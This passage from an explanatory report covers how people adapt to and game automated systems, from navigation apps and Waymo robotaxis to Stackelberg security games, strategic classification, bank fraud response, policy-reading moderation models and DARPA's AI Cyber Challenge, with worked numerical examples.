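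The recommendations in this simulation were based on typical traffic conditions, so they didn't change when the simulated drivers caused a jam. Cornacchia and colleagues expect that a live feedback loop would concentrate traffic further. It could also spread traffic out, since an app that detects a jam on the main road may start recommending the hill road.

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment that Google has since run on real drivers in ten large American cities. For six months, Google Maps alternated between days of normal routing and days when it steered trips away from about 100 congested stretches of road in each city. It redirected drivers only when another route would take about as long, and changed its advice for fewer than 2 per cent of trips. Speeds rose by about 2 per cent on the targeted stretches and by about 0.35 per cent across all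 the affected roads, including those that received the extra traffic, so the rerouting did more than move congestion elsewhere.

The two-road example shows how such a small change can help. At the user equilibrium, both routes take 25 minutes, so moving 20 drivers to the hill road doesn't lengthen their trips. It saves each of the 730 drivers left on the main road 24 seconds. But if the change were permanent, others would notice that the main road was faster and fill it again. The drivers in Google's experiment had little chance to notice this, because the routing changed from day to day. The experiment therefore measured the benefit before most people could adapt.

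### Shortcuts through side streets

Navigation apps have also sent drivers down residential streets. According to Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* (2019), the apps minimise each driver's travel time without considering whether those streets can absorb the traffic. Traffic engineers told the NZ Herald that this was a downside of technology that otherwise helped cars get past bottlenecks. Officials in Maryland and Washington, DC, had begun working with the app Waze to get live data on potholes and tailbacks.

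City Monitor reports that some residents of quiet American streets found they could keep traffic away by sending Waze false reports of accidents. This is adversarial drift on a small scale. Towns also have remedies that don't depend on data, such as speed bumps, bollards and one-way restrictions. A bollard keeps working however the app changes, so, like the chip in a bank card, it is closer to a one-time cost.

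Rerouting can also reduce air pollution on residential streets. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulated traffic in the village of Schattdorf and found less nitrogen dioxide near homes when 5 per cent of vehicles could change route every six minutes. Raising the share to 10 or 15 per cent made little further difference, because few drivers still had a faster alternative. The result comes from a single simulation run, in a village with several parallel roads.

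### The crosswalk game

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, imagined Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050, when self-driving cars are everywhere. The article introduced a paper, published in a planning journal in 2018, that treats a pedestrian crossing as a game of chicken. The pedestrian and the driver each want the other to give way, but would rather give way than collide.

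Pedestrians often wait because a human driver might be distracted, drunk or impatient. Suppose waiting for a car takes 10 seconds, and someone would wait up to 1,000 hours to avoid being hit. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in 360,000. Few people would trust an unknown driver that much. But if a car is certain to stop, the pedestrian does best by stepping out every time. UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked, summarised the prediction as pedestrians acting "with impunity". Automated cars would then be slower in cities, which could discourage people from adopting them.

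The prediction assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that those who can't may wait to make sure a car has seen them. Many robotaxis are easy to recognise, so this uncertainty may offer them little protection.

The prediction also assumes that the cars always stop, and some haven't. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo robotaxis failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco in one week. By the arithmetic above, even much rarer failures would give pedestrians a reason to wait.

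### How people behave near robotaxis

The most direct evidence that drivers take advantage of automated cars comes from Waymo's own recordings. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the other cars. Among cut-ins at similar speeds, the difference was still 1.74 metres.

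Drivers may leave less room when cutting in front of a Waymo because they expect it to brake. But Waymos also keep a larger distance from the car ahead, which Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge could affect the gaps other drivers use. The median driver cutting in front of a Waymo was also going 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for those cutting in front of human-driven cars, and a driver who is pulling away needs less room. Gaps below five metres were less common in front of Waymos, at 9 per cent compared with 14 per cent for human-driven cars.

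*Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026) reports a US government experiment that separated the effect of a car's appearance from the effect of how it drives. The same vehicle travelled a fixed freeway route, sometimes looking like an ordinary car and sometimes made to look self-driving. Nearby drivers stared longer at the "self-driving" car and took longer to pass it. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in tailgating or cutting in. They could have missed a small difference, but the result makes it more likely that the shorter gaps in front of Waymos came from how the cars drove rather than from what people believed about them.

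Evidence on pedestrians is also mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a survey of 493 people in Australia, who said they were more willing to cross in front of automated cars than human drivers in risky situations. Other studies found that pedestrians hesitated. Survey answers and short trials with unfamiliar cars may not predict how people behave once they meet robotaxis every day.

In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked 33 participants to cross a public road in China as often as they safely could for 20 minutes while robotaxis drove past. Participants' trust in the cars rose. Those who reported more careless habits as pedestrians also trusted the cars more, perhaps because the cars had stopped safely whenever these pedestrians made a mistake. Millard-Ball's argument depends on this kind of learning,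 but the published analysis does not cover whether people began to cross more boldly.

Even without hostile behaviour, experience with human-driven cars may be a poor guide to how pedestrians act around automated ones. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) trained a model on pedestrians' dangerous encounters with human-driven cars, then applied it to encounters with automated ones. The model predicted walking speeds mostly between 1.5 and 2.5 metres a second, but real pedestrians mostly walked at 1.0 to 1.5. They may have been more cautious or felt less need to hurry. A car's designer would need to know which explanation is right in order to predict what pedestrians would do next.

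### How Waymo made its cars more assertive

Waymo has already changed how its cars deal with people. *It's Not Your Imagination* (SFist, June 2025) reported that the cars had started rolling forward when a pedestrian had nearly cleared a crosswalk, as many human drivers do. Later that year, a Waymo manager told Bindley (*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025) that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". The manager said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. The cars had also learned to cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck.

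In the crosswalk game, a car that sometimes insists on its turn gives other people less reason to push in, and it can do this without threatening anyone already in its path. But the changes to the cars don't prove that people had learned to exploit the old ones. Like Epic's sepsis tool, the old cars may have been wrong from the start. If they were too timid on their first day, they would have needed the same correction even if nobody around them had changed.

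### Why traffic is less like fraud

Most road users want to reach their destination, and few gain anything by confusing a car's software. Their options are also limited. A pedestrian can step out earlier, but can't invent a new way to cross the road every month, as a fraudster can invent a new scam. Braking distances stay the same, and road rules change slowly. Safe Home Alabama's *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars* describes nearly two dozen attacks on driverless vehicles in Chandler, Arizona. Even these did little to make what the cars had learned about traffic out of date, because slashing a tyre stops a car without changing how other people drive.

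People's responses to a car that drives in a fixed way may therefore settle, as repeated retraining does when people respond weakly enough to the model. They could settle into behavior the operator dislikes, such as pedestrians never waiting for the car, but the car would predict that behavior correctly. A major software change or a large rise in the number of robotaxis could start the adjustment again. This makes adaptation closer to a one-time task for each city and driving style than to the continuing work of fighting fraud.

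Operators also have to keep learning as they expand to new places, even if what they learned earlier remains valid. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they are not prepared for as the company expands to 15 American cities.

To find out whether people stop adapting, researchers would need to follow behaviour at the same crossings and junctions for several years, recording when pedestrians step out, how much room drivers leave, and which software version each robotaxi is running. Taking the same measurements around human-driven cars would show whether road habits were changing anyway. Crash records are too coarse for this. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than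 human drivers, but warned that the current reporting system couldn't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

Waymo's staggered launches would help researchers separate the effect of people learning about the cars from other changes. According to figures cited by IIHS, Waymo's driverless mileage grew from 74,000 in Phoenix in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, and from 140,000 in Los Angeles in 2023 to 5.03 million in 2024. Researchers could train a model on how people behaved around the cars in each city's first year, freeze it, and score it on every later year. If people adapt only once, the model's error should rise as they get used to the cars and then level off, about three years later in Los Angeles than in Phoenix. If the error kept rising in both cities while the software and the number of robotaxis stayed the same, and predictions about human-driven cars did not get worse,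 that would suggest that people keep adapting and that traffic is more like fraud than it now appears.

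## Planning for an adversary's response with Stackelberg security games

When Waymo made its cars more assertive, it considered how other people would respond. Since 2007, security agencies have similarly used Stackelberg games to plan patrols around attackers' responses. If an agency can calculate where attackers will go after studying its patrols, it doesn't have to learn this from actual attacks.

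### One patrol and two piers

In a Stackelberg security game, the defender is the leader and commits to a plan, which the attacker, as the follower, studies before striking. Tambe, Jain and colleagues (2012) point out in *Game Theory for Security* that this model suits attackers who watch a site and prepare carefully before they act.

Suppose one patrol boat protects two piers. If an attacker strikes an unguarded pier, the defender loses 10 at the first pier or 4 at the second. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, and an attack on a guarded pier achieves nothing.

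A defender who relied on experience might send the boat wherever the last attack fell. While the boat guards the first pier, the attacker hits the second and the defender loses 4. The boat then moves to the second pier, so the attacker hits the first and the defender loses 10. The losses average 7 per attack, and a longer record of attacks doesn't reduce them. A defender who always kept the boat at the first pier would lose only 4 per attack.

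A mixed strategy does better still. The defender picks the boat's position at random each night, but with fixed odds. Let p be the chance that the boat guards the first pier:

1. An attack on the first pier succeeds when the boat is at the second, so it costs 10 × (1 − p) on average.
2. An attack on the second pier costs 4 × p on average.
3. The attacker will choose whichever is larger. The defender wants the larger one to be as small as possible, which happens when the two are equal.
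4. Setting 10 × (1 − p) equal to 4 × p gives p = 10/14, or about 71 per cent. The average loss is then 2.86 at either pier.

An attacker who knows the odds still doesn't know where the boat will be tonight. The plan also keeps working as attackers respond to it, because it was designed for their best response. If the piers and their values never change, the plan has to be found only once.

### When the attacker has other aims

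An attacker doesn't always gain what the defender loses. Some terrorists, for example, might welcome the publicity from a failed attack. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) reports that early security systems allowed for this possibility.

Suppose the attacker cares equally about both piers, although an attack on the first still harms the defender more. The attacker will go to whichever pier the boat guards less, and will have no preference if the defender splits the boat's time equally. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is the defender's best plan assuming that an attacker with no preference picks the target the defender would rather lose. Here, the defender guards each pier half the time and loses 2 on average at the second.

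Tambe and colleagues explain that a defender can make this seemingly optimistic assumption true with a tiny change to the plan. If the boat guards the first pier 51 per cent of the time, the attacker has a reason to prefer the second pier, and the average loss is 2.04.

The 51 per cent plan loses less than 2.86 only if the defender is right about what the attacker wants. If the attacker values the piers at 10 and 4, that plan loses 4.9 at the first pier. The 71 per cent plan loses 2.86 whatever the attacker wants. A defender can therefore gain by tailoring a plan to one opponent, but here misjudging that opponent would lose more than twice what tailoring gains.

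### Where security agencies have used these games

Researchers at the University of Southern California and their partners built most of the systems that agencies have used.

| System | Use | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police, from August 2007 | Calculations, laboratory games, arrest records, expert opinion |
| IRIS | US air marshals, from October 2009 | Official review |
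| PROTECT | US Coast Guard in Boston, from April 2011 | Simulations, patrol records, a mock attack team |
| TRUSTS | Los Angeles Metro, trial in 2013 | Controlled trial on real fare evaders |
| PAWS | Protected areas in Uganda and Cambodia, among others | Field tests on real poachers |

ARMOR schedules checkpoints on the roads into the airport and patrols by dog teams in its eight terminals. Before 2007, the police ran one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order, so an observer could work out where the next one would be. In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) calculated that three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six on a uniformly random schedule. They assumed that attackers behave as the model predicts.

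Taylor and colleagues also tested whether the plans depended on exact estimates of the damage from an attack. When they multiplied the defender's losses from successful attacks by four, the plans for one or three checkpoints stayed the same and the plans for two changed slightly. This was an easy test because it kept the losses in the same proportion to one another. In the piers example, multiplying both losses by four would leave the best plan at 71 per cent, but doubling only the second would change it to 56 per cent.

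In the laboratory, paid volunteers played attackers in a game about pirates guarding treasure. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniformly random ones whether the volunteers could see the pirates' strategy perfectly or not at all. At the airport, police found firearms in seven stops in January 2009 and reported more seizures of guns and drugs than before. But the airport had also increased its security budget and started running several checkpoints at once, which would have produced more seizures under any schedule. People with guns in their cars had probably not studied the checkpoints, so the seizures show little about how well the schedules work against attackers who have.

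Nobody can count the attacks that ARMOR deterred. Switching it off on some days would provide a comparison, but Taylor and colleagues considered that impractical at best and unethical at worst. According to *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the police evaluated ARMOR themselves and then used it for another ten years.

IRIS chooses which flights air marshals should board, a much larger problem because each marshal has to fly a series of flights that ends where it began. Perrault and colleagues report that the Transportation Security Administration evaluated the system and found it useful, which is evidence that officials approved of it but not of how hijackers responded.

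PROTECT plans Coast Guard patrols around a port. Before the Coast Guard adopted it in Boston, patrols peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another, and the most valuable targets did not always get the most visits. Both patterns disappeared after the change. A team of Coast Guard staff who assessed the port from a terrorist's point of view also judged that deterrence had improved.

Boat crews had documented no illegal activity before the change but reported some afterward, although the Coast Guard had added no boats or staff. An and colleagues take this as a sign that PROTECT worked. However, the mock attack team had also given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, which may be why reports increased.

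Officers were suspicious of the random schedules at first. During a 60-day test, one user noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. and asked whether the program was broken. If each day's patrol is equally likely to start at any hour, about two of the 24 hours will go unused over 60 days by chance.

### The trial on fare evaders

Los Angeles Metro passengers could board without passing a barrier, and officers checked tickets on trains and at stations. Fare evasion gave researchers a large number of real offenders, which counter-terrorism could not. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) calls TRUSTS the only one of the infrastructure systems that had been truly evaluated in the field.

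Late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers, so researchers first had to redesign the schedules. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) reports the trial that followed, on one train line over 21 weekdays. Officers followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and random ones on ten, without knowing which they had. A phone app gave them a new schedule whenever something delayed them.

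| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Warnings, citations and arrests | 15.5 | 9.6 |

Officers on the game-theoretic schedules caught 63 per cent more fare evaders, even though officers on the random schedules had used their own judgement to go somewhere better on eight of the ten days. But the officers on the game-theoretic schedules also checked 59 per cent more passengers. Officers caught about 16 per cent of the people they checked under either schedule, so almost all the improvement came from sending them where there were more passengers.

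Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too short for riders to learn the patrol pattern and respond to it. They also could not test whether simply stationing officers at the busiest places would have worked as well. Riders might have learned to avoid officers in fixed places, but only a longer trial could show that. They suggested a year-long experiment to see how riders would react, but noted that security agencies usually avoid long trials.

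### Predicting where poachers will go

PAWS is also used against real opponents, in this case poachers. At one point, Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda had only 60 rangers to patrol almost 4,000 square kilometres. PAWS uses past patrol records to predict where poachers will set snares, calculates how much effort rangers should spend in each area, and plans routes they can walk.

In Queen Elizabeth National Park, also in Uganda, researchers sent rangers to two areas they rarely patrolled but where the model predicted poaching. The rangers found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91 per cent of past months. In a later eight-month test covering 27 areas, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked where the model predicted a high threat as where it predicted a low one.

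Researchers then tested the predictions in Murchison Falls and in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports that rangers in Murchison Falls detected poaching in 38 one-kilometre squares over five months.

These tests show that the model could find poachers, including in places where rangers seldom went. But they mainly tested prediction, not whether poachers moved after rangers changed their patrols. If correct predictions led rangers to an area and poachers then left it, those predictions would soon be out of date. Measuring this effect would require tracking snares for several years in the newly patrolled areas and the areas around them.

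### Attackers who choose imperfectly

In the piers example, attackers always find the best target. Real attackers may misjudge the odds or act on habit. In the quantal response model, people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability that an attacker picks a target with expected gain U is proportional to e^(λU), where λ measures how reliably the attacker chooses well.

If the boat splits its time equally, an attack on the first pier gains 5 on average and an attack on the second gains 2. An attacker with a λ of zero chooses at random and hits the first pier half the time. This rises to 82 per cent when λ is 0.5 and 95 per cent when it is 1. The meaning of a given λ depends on the units used for the gains.

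Researchers fit λ by finding the value that makes the recorded choices most probable. If 82 of 100 attacks hit the first pier, the best estimate of λ is about 0.5. *The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior* (2018) describes fitting a separate λ to each player in a security game, because some people choose more carefully than others.

A more flexible version replaces the expected gain with a weighted sum of things the attacker can see, such as the reward, the penalty and the amount of protection. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) explains that the weights represent what attackers focus on. An attacker might, for instance, care about the size of the reward but barely notice how often guards come past.

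Early versions of PAWS used a model like this, with features such as animal density, the slope of the ground and past patrols. It was only partly successful. Rangers recorded few snares for the size of the park and sometimes missed snares that were there, so a record of no poaching was unreliable. A later version trained separate models for different levels of patrol effort, because finding no snares is stronger evidence of no poaching when the search was long.

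Counter-terrorism agencies have even less data. PROTECT's developers had no record of attacks on Boston's port from which to estimate λ. They found that, with Boston's payoffs, an attacker would choose almost at random when λ was 0.5 and almost perfectly when it was 4. Coast Guard experts recommended considering a broad range of values, so the developers considered the whole range between these two and chose the plan that did best on average. In simulations, this plan did better throughout that range than one designed for perfect attackers. Its advantage grew when boats did not follow their schedules exactly.

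*Human-Agent Decision-making* reports that allowing for imperfect attackers also improved the defender's results in laboratory experiments, whether novices or security experts played the attackers. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) used the same kind of data to train the attacker model to produce good patrols instead of the most accurate predictions. This improved the defender's results by 33 per cent with eight targets and 20 games to learn from, but the ordinary method did better with fewer than ten games.

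### How models of attackers go stale

A model of people's mistakes becomes outdated when they stop making those mistakes. Suppose the defender of the piers estimates that λ is 0.5. The best plan against such attackers is to guard the first pier 78 per cent of the time. The defender then loses 2.76 per attack on average, which is 0.10 less than the 2.86 lost under the cautious plan. If the attackers later learn to choose perfectly, they will all go to the second pier and the average loss will rise to 3.12, which is 0.26 more than under the cautious plan.

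*Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* similarly criticizes models fitted to past attacks for not allowing for attackers who adapt after a success or failure. A poacher whose snares keep disappearing will probably try somewhere else, even if the animals and terrain are unchanged. The paper also disputes the idea that enough data from the early rounds will produce a reliable model. One reason to agree is that attacks recorded under one patrol plan may reveal little about how attackers would respond to a very different plan.

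Laboratory data have this problem too. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning* used data from games in which volunteers made 30 to 45 recorded attacks. It notes that their choices may have depended on learning during the experiment and on where a target appeared on the screen, neither of which the model accounted for. An agency that planned its patrols around volunteers' early mistakes could be unprepared for an opponent with years of practice.

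### Learning what an attacker wants

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's aims can try different plans and watch how the attacker responds. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) studies how to use those responses to find the best plan to commit to.

With two piers, the defender only needs to find how much protection at the first makes the attacker switch to the second. Suppose the boat guards the first pier half the time and the attacker still goes there. The defender then tries 75 per cent, and the attacker switches, so the defender next tries 62.5 per cent, halfway between the two. Each attack halves the remaining range, so ten attacks locate the switching point to within a tenth of a percentage point.

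*Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* gives a method for security games in which the number of attacks required grows as n³, where n is the number of targets, compared with n^6.5 for an earlier method. With ten targets, n³ is 1,000 and n^6.5 is over three million, before multiplying both by the same factor for precision. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) identifies cases in which both the newer method and Letchford and colleagues' original one fail.

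Even the better figure is impractical for an airport, which can't wait for a thousand attacks. It is more realistic in Murchison Falls, where rangers remove over a thousand snares a year, although they would have to know which poachers had observed which patrols. Faster computers reduce the time it takes to calculate each plan, but not the number of responses the defender has to see.

The defender may also face a different attacker each day. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, assume that the defender knows the several possible types of attacker but not which type will come next. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) improves their result. If losses range from 0 to 1 and there are k types, the defender's average loss over T days exceeds that of the best fixed plan by at most 2√(k/T). For five types, that limit falls to 0.1 after 2,000 days, or about five and a half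 years.

This guarantee holds whatever order the attackers arrive in. *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026) proposes an efficient method for a similar problem. But the defender in Balcan and colleagues' model starts with a complete list of attacker types and what each wants, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker whose aim isn't on the list.

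### Attackers who mislead the learner

An attacker who knows that the defender is learning has a reason to mislead the defender. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) criticises earlier methods for assuming that attackers respond truthfully. In the pier example, an attacker who values the piers at 10 and 4 could pretend to value them equally by always striking whichever one the boat guards less. The defender would conclude that guarding the first pier 51 per cent of the time is enough to send attacks to the second.

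Once the defender adopts that plan, the attacker stops pretending and attacks the first pier, gaining 4.9 instead of the 2.86 available under the cautious plan. The deception lowers the attacker's gains during the learning period, because some early attacks go to the less profitable pier, but it is worthwhile if the defender then takes long enough to notice.

In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) study opponents who accept worse results now in order to mislead a learner and do better later. They use learning methods that tolerate some misleading responses. A defender can also avoid changing the plan much after any single attack, so that the attacker gains less by misleading the defender, but this makes the defender slower to adapt to real changes.

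Scams that begin with small, normal-looking payments can mislead a bank's model in much the same way, even though none of its experience has gone stale.

### Decision rules that people can game

A lender's approval rule is also a commitment. *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, describes a game in which a "jury" publishes a rule and a "contestant" then changes their features to get a better decision if the benefit exceeds the cost. The jury wants the rule that is most accurate after contestants respond. Dalvi and colleagues used similar reasoning for their spam filter, with the spammer's lost sales as the cost.

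Suppose people with a credit score of at least 60 repay their loans and everyone else defaults. Raising a score by one point without becoming a safer borrower costs £10, and a loan is worth £100 to the applicant. If the lender approves everyone with a score of 60 or more, applicants who start between 50 and 59 will pay to reach 60 and then default. If the lender requires 70 instead, applicants who start at 60 or above can still reach the cut-off without spending more than the loan is worth to them, but those below 60 can't. The rule is then accurate again, and the lender can find it without first losing money on gamed applications.

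Some reliable borrowers do pay for this accuracy. Someone with a score of 60 has to spend £100 raising it to get the decision they already deserved.

The lender's records would also be misleading. Everyone who started between 60 and 69 moved up to 70, so the records show nobody in that range. A test on those records would suggest that a cut-off of 60 works as well as 70. If the lender adopted the lower cut-off, applicants who started between 50 and 59 would start gaming the rule.

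*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) uses Stackelberg regret, which compares a learner with the best fixed rule while accounting for how people would have responded to that rule. Ordinary regret treats the recorded data as if they would have been the same under any rule. In *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019) proved that, in the worst case, a method's average regret can approach zero on either measure without doing so on the other. A company that tests its models only on old records may therefore choose a worse model the more carefully it optimises the test score.

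Finding the best rule is harder when people have many features and different ways to change them. Hardt and colleagues proved that a simple cut-off is best for one special class of cost functions. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the game to people who want different outcomes. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a case of performative prediction, and notes that finding the overall best rule is computationally intractable in general. So some of the difficulty comes from limited computing power rather than a lack of real-world feedback.

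The plan also depends on the cost of gaming. If a company starts selling a service that raises scores for £5 a point, applicants who start at 50 can afford to reach 70, and the lender needs a cut-off of 80. The lender might see the service advertised in time to change the cut-off. Otherwise, it may not find out until borrowers begin to default.

### A target missing from the plan

Suppose the port in the first example opens a third pier, and an attack there causes a loss of 6. The defender overlooks it and keeps the old plan, which guards the first pier 71 per cent of the time and the second 29 per cent. The attacker can now hit the third pier every time, and the defender loses 6 per attack.

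If the defender adds the third pier to the calculation, the best plan guards the three piers 61.3, 3.2 and 35.5 per cent of the time. The average loss at each pier is then 3.87. The defender needs no record of how attackers respond to three piers, because the calculation works out their responses. One attack on the third pier, or a map that shows it, is enough to prompt the change.

Planning can replace this kind of experience. When the defender knows what attackers can do and what each outcome is worth, it can calculate how they will respond and allow for that in advance. Its performance then need not keep falling as attackers switch among known options.

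Solving the game can't reveal an option that nobody has listed. ARMOR had an advantage because terrorists couldn't change the set of airport terminals, whereas criminals can invent new kinds of fraud. A bank might work out how thieves would switch between copying cards, stealing card numbers and breaking into accounts. If its list did not include persuading cardholders to disclose their passcodes, even a perfect solution to the game would leave that route open. The bank would have to learn about a new type of fraud from an investigator, another bank or a victim.

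Wrong values cause losses too. If an attack on the second of the original two piers causes a loss of 8 instead of 4, the 71 per cent plan loses 5.71 there, while the best plan would lose 4.44. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2018) write in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* that an algorithm's plan can be only as good as the game it is given. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009) say in *Security Applications* that a system on the scale of IRIS may need thousands or even hundreds of thousands of values, which the developers had to obtain largely from experts.

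Defenders can keep some of those values current without waiting for an attack. ARMOR's developers used data on how many passengers were in each part of the airport at different times of day, and an airport can count passengers every day. A bank can track how much money customers send through each type of payment. It is much harder to measure what a new fraud costs to carry out, or how many people will fall for it, until criminals have tried it.

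## Whether defenders can update faster than attackers adapt

When a bank first hears of a new kind of scam from a victim, it still has several things to do before it can stop the next case. Suppose they take this long:

| Step | What the bank does | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Realises that something new is happening | 20 |
| Labelling | Confirms which payments were fraudulent | 10 |
| Updating | Retrains the model or writes a new rule | 2 |
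| Testing | Checks that the change won't block honest customers | 4 |
| Releasing | Puts the change into use everywhere | 4 |

Suppose criminals need 20 days to find another scam after the bank blocks the last one. They then have a working scam for 40 days out of every 60, or 67 per cent of the time. Making retraining instant would reduce that share only to 66 per cent, while halving the time the bank takes to notice a scam would reduce it to 60 per cent.

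If both sides become twice as fast, criminals still have a working scam 67 per cent of the time, but the bank has to repeat its cycle about 12 times a year instead of six. In this example, AI helps the bank only if it shortens the bank's whole cycle by a larger proportion than it shortens the criminals' search.

### Choosing which cases to label

Active learning reduces the work of labelling. In the malware tests, labelling only the 1 per cent of new apps that Drebin classified with least confidence gave Drebin more than half the benefit of full monthly retraining. An analyst can examine an app as soon as it appears, so having fewer apps to label makes updates quicker. A bank gains less when it has to contact a customer to find out whether a payment was genuine.

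The method also depends on the model being unsure about the right cases. Suppose a new scam accounts for 50 of a bank's 100,000 daily payments, and investigators can check 200 payments a day. If they pick at random, they will find a scam payment about every ten days. If the model is unsure about the scam payments and few others, investigators will see them all on the first day. But if the model confidently rates them as honest, investigators will never see them.

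The bank can protect itself by setting aside 50 of the 200 checks for random payments. It would then take about 40 days on average to find a scam that the model confidently misses. Active learning is least useful against frauds that look ordinary, such as the passcode thefts, because the model is confident that they are legitimate.

### Changing a rule without retraining

A conventional moderation filter learns a platform's rules from thousands of labelled posts, so changing a rule means relabelling posts and retraining the filter. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, each model takes a written policy together with the post, and gives a verdict and its reasons. For example, a gaming forum could write a policy on posts that discuss cheating, and a review site could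 write one on fake reviews.

A moderator who notices a new code word for a drug can add a sentence to the policy, and the model will apply it to the next post. This could cut the updating step from days to minutes. Testing may also be faster. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, developers can read the model's full chain of reasoning, which may reveal that it has misinterpreted a rule. They would still need to test the new wording on innocent posts, because a rule that catches dealers may also flag people who use the word in its ordinary sense.

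OpenAI acknowledged that this flexible approach is less accurate on complex tasks than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3 per cent on OpenAI's internal test of several policies, compared with 43.2 per cent for GPT-5, a much bigger general-purpose model. These scores don't show how often the model would misapply a single rule. A platform could use a policy-reading model for the first weeks after a new trick appears, then switch to a trained classifier once it has enough examples.

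Continual learning usually means adjusting a model's parameters a little at a time as new cases arrive. A written policy achieves some of the same effect without changing the parameters, and so does looking up recent payments when scoring a new one. AI agents in use in 2026 can also use recent events this way. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the harness, the software around a model that manages memory and gives the model context for its actions. An agent with a record of what failed an hour ago can try something else without the model being retrained.

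Keeping new information in a policy or a set of notes, rather than training the model on it, helps when old tricks return, as some spam tricks did. Training on the newest cases can make a model worse at recognising older ones, whereas an old rule stays in the policy until someone deletes it. But a policy or notes can only help a model use abilities it already has. If a model can't follow a meaning spread over five messages, telling it that people hide meanings this way may not be enough.

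### Finding and fixing flaws before an attack

Software defenders have an advantage over banks, because they can run a program themselves to see whether an attack on it works, without waiting for a victim. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how far AI could exploit this advantage in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that found and patched flaws in real C and Java projects without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition. The organisers planted flaws in the code so that they could count how many the systems missed.

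DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives these results for the final round in 2025:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 of 70 |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 of 70 |
| Average time to patch | 45 minutes |
| Code analysed | 54 million lines |
| Total spent on computing and language models | $359,000 |
| Average cost of a successful task | about $152 |
| Real flaws found | 18 |

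Successful tasks included demonstrating a flaw and supplying a patch. Dividing the total cost by the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched gives a much higher figure, about $8,300 per flaw. That total includes unsuccessful work and the cost of seven teams searching the same code. Even $8,300 may be cheap for a serious flaw, since companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting one.

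DARPA announced separately that 86 per cent of the flaws were found and 68 per cent were patched, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. The final's percentages fit a total of 63, the number of challenges given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, rather than the 70 flaws in the presentation. The improvement is large, although the two rounds were not the same test, since the final covered 28 software projects and the semifinal only five.

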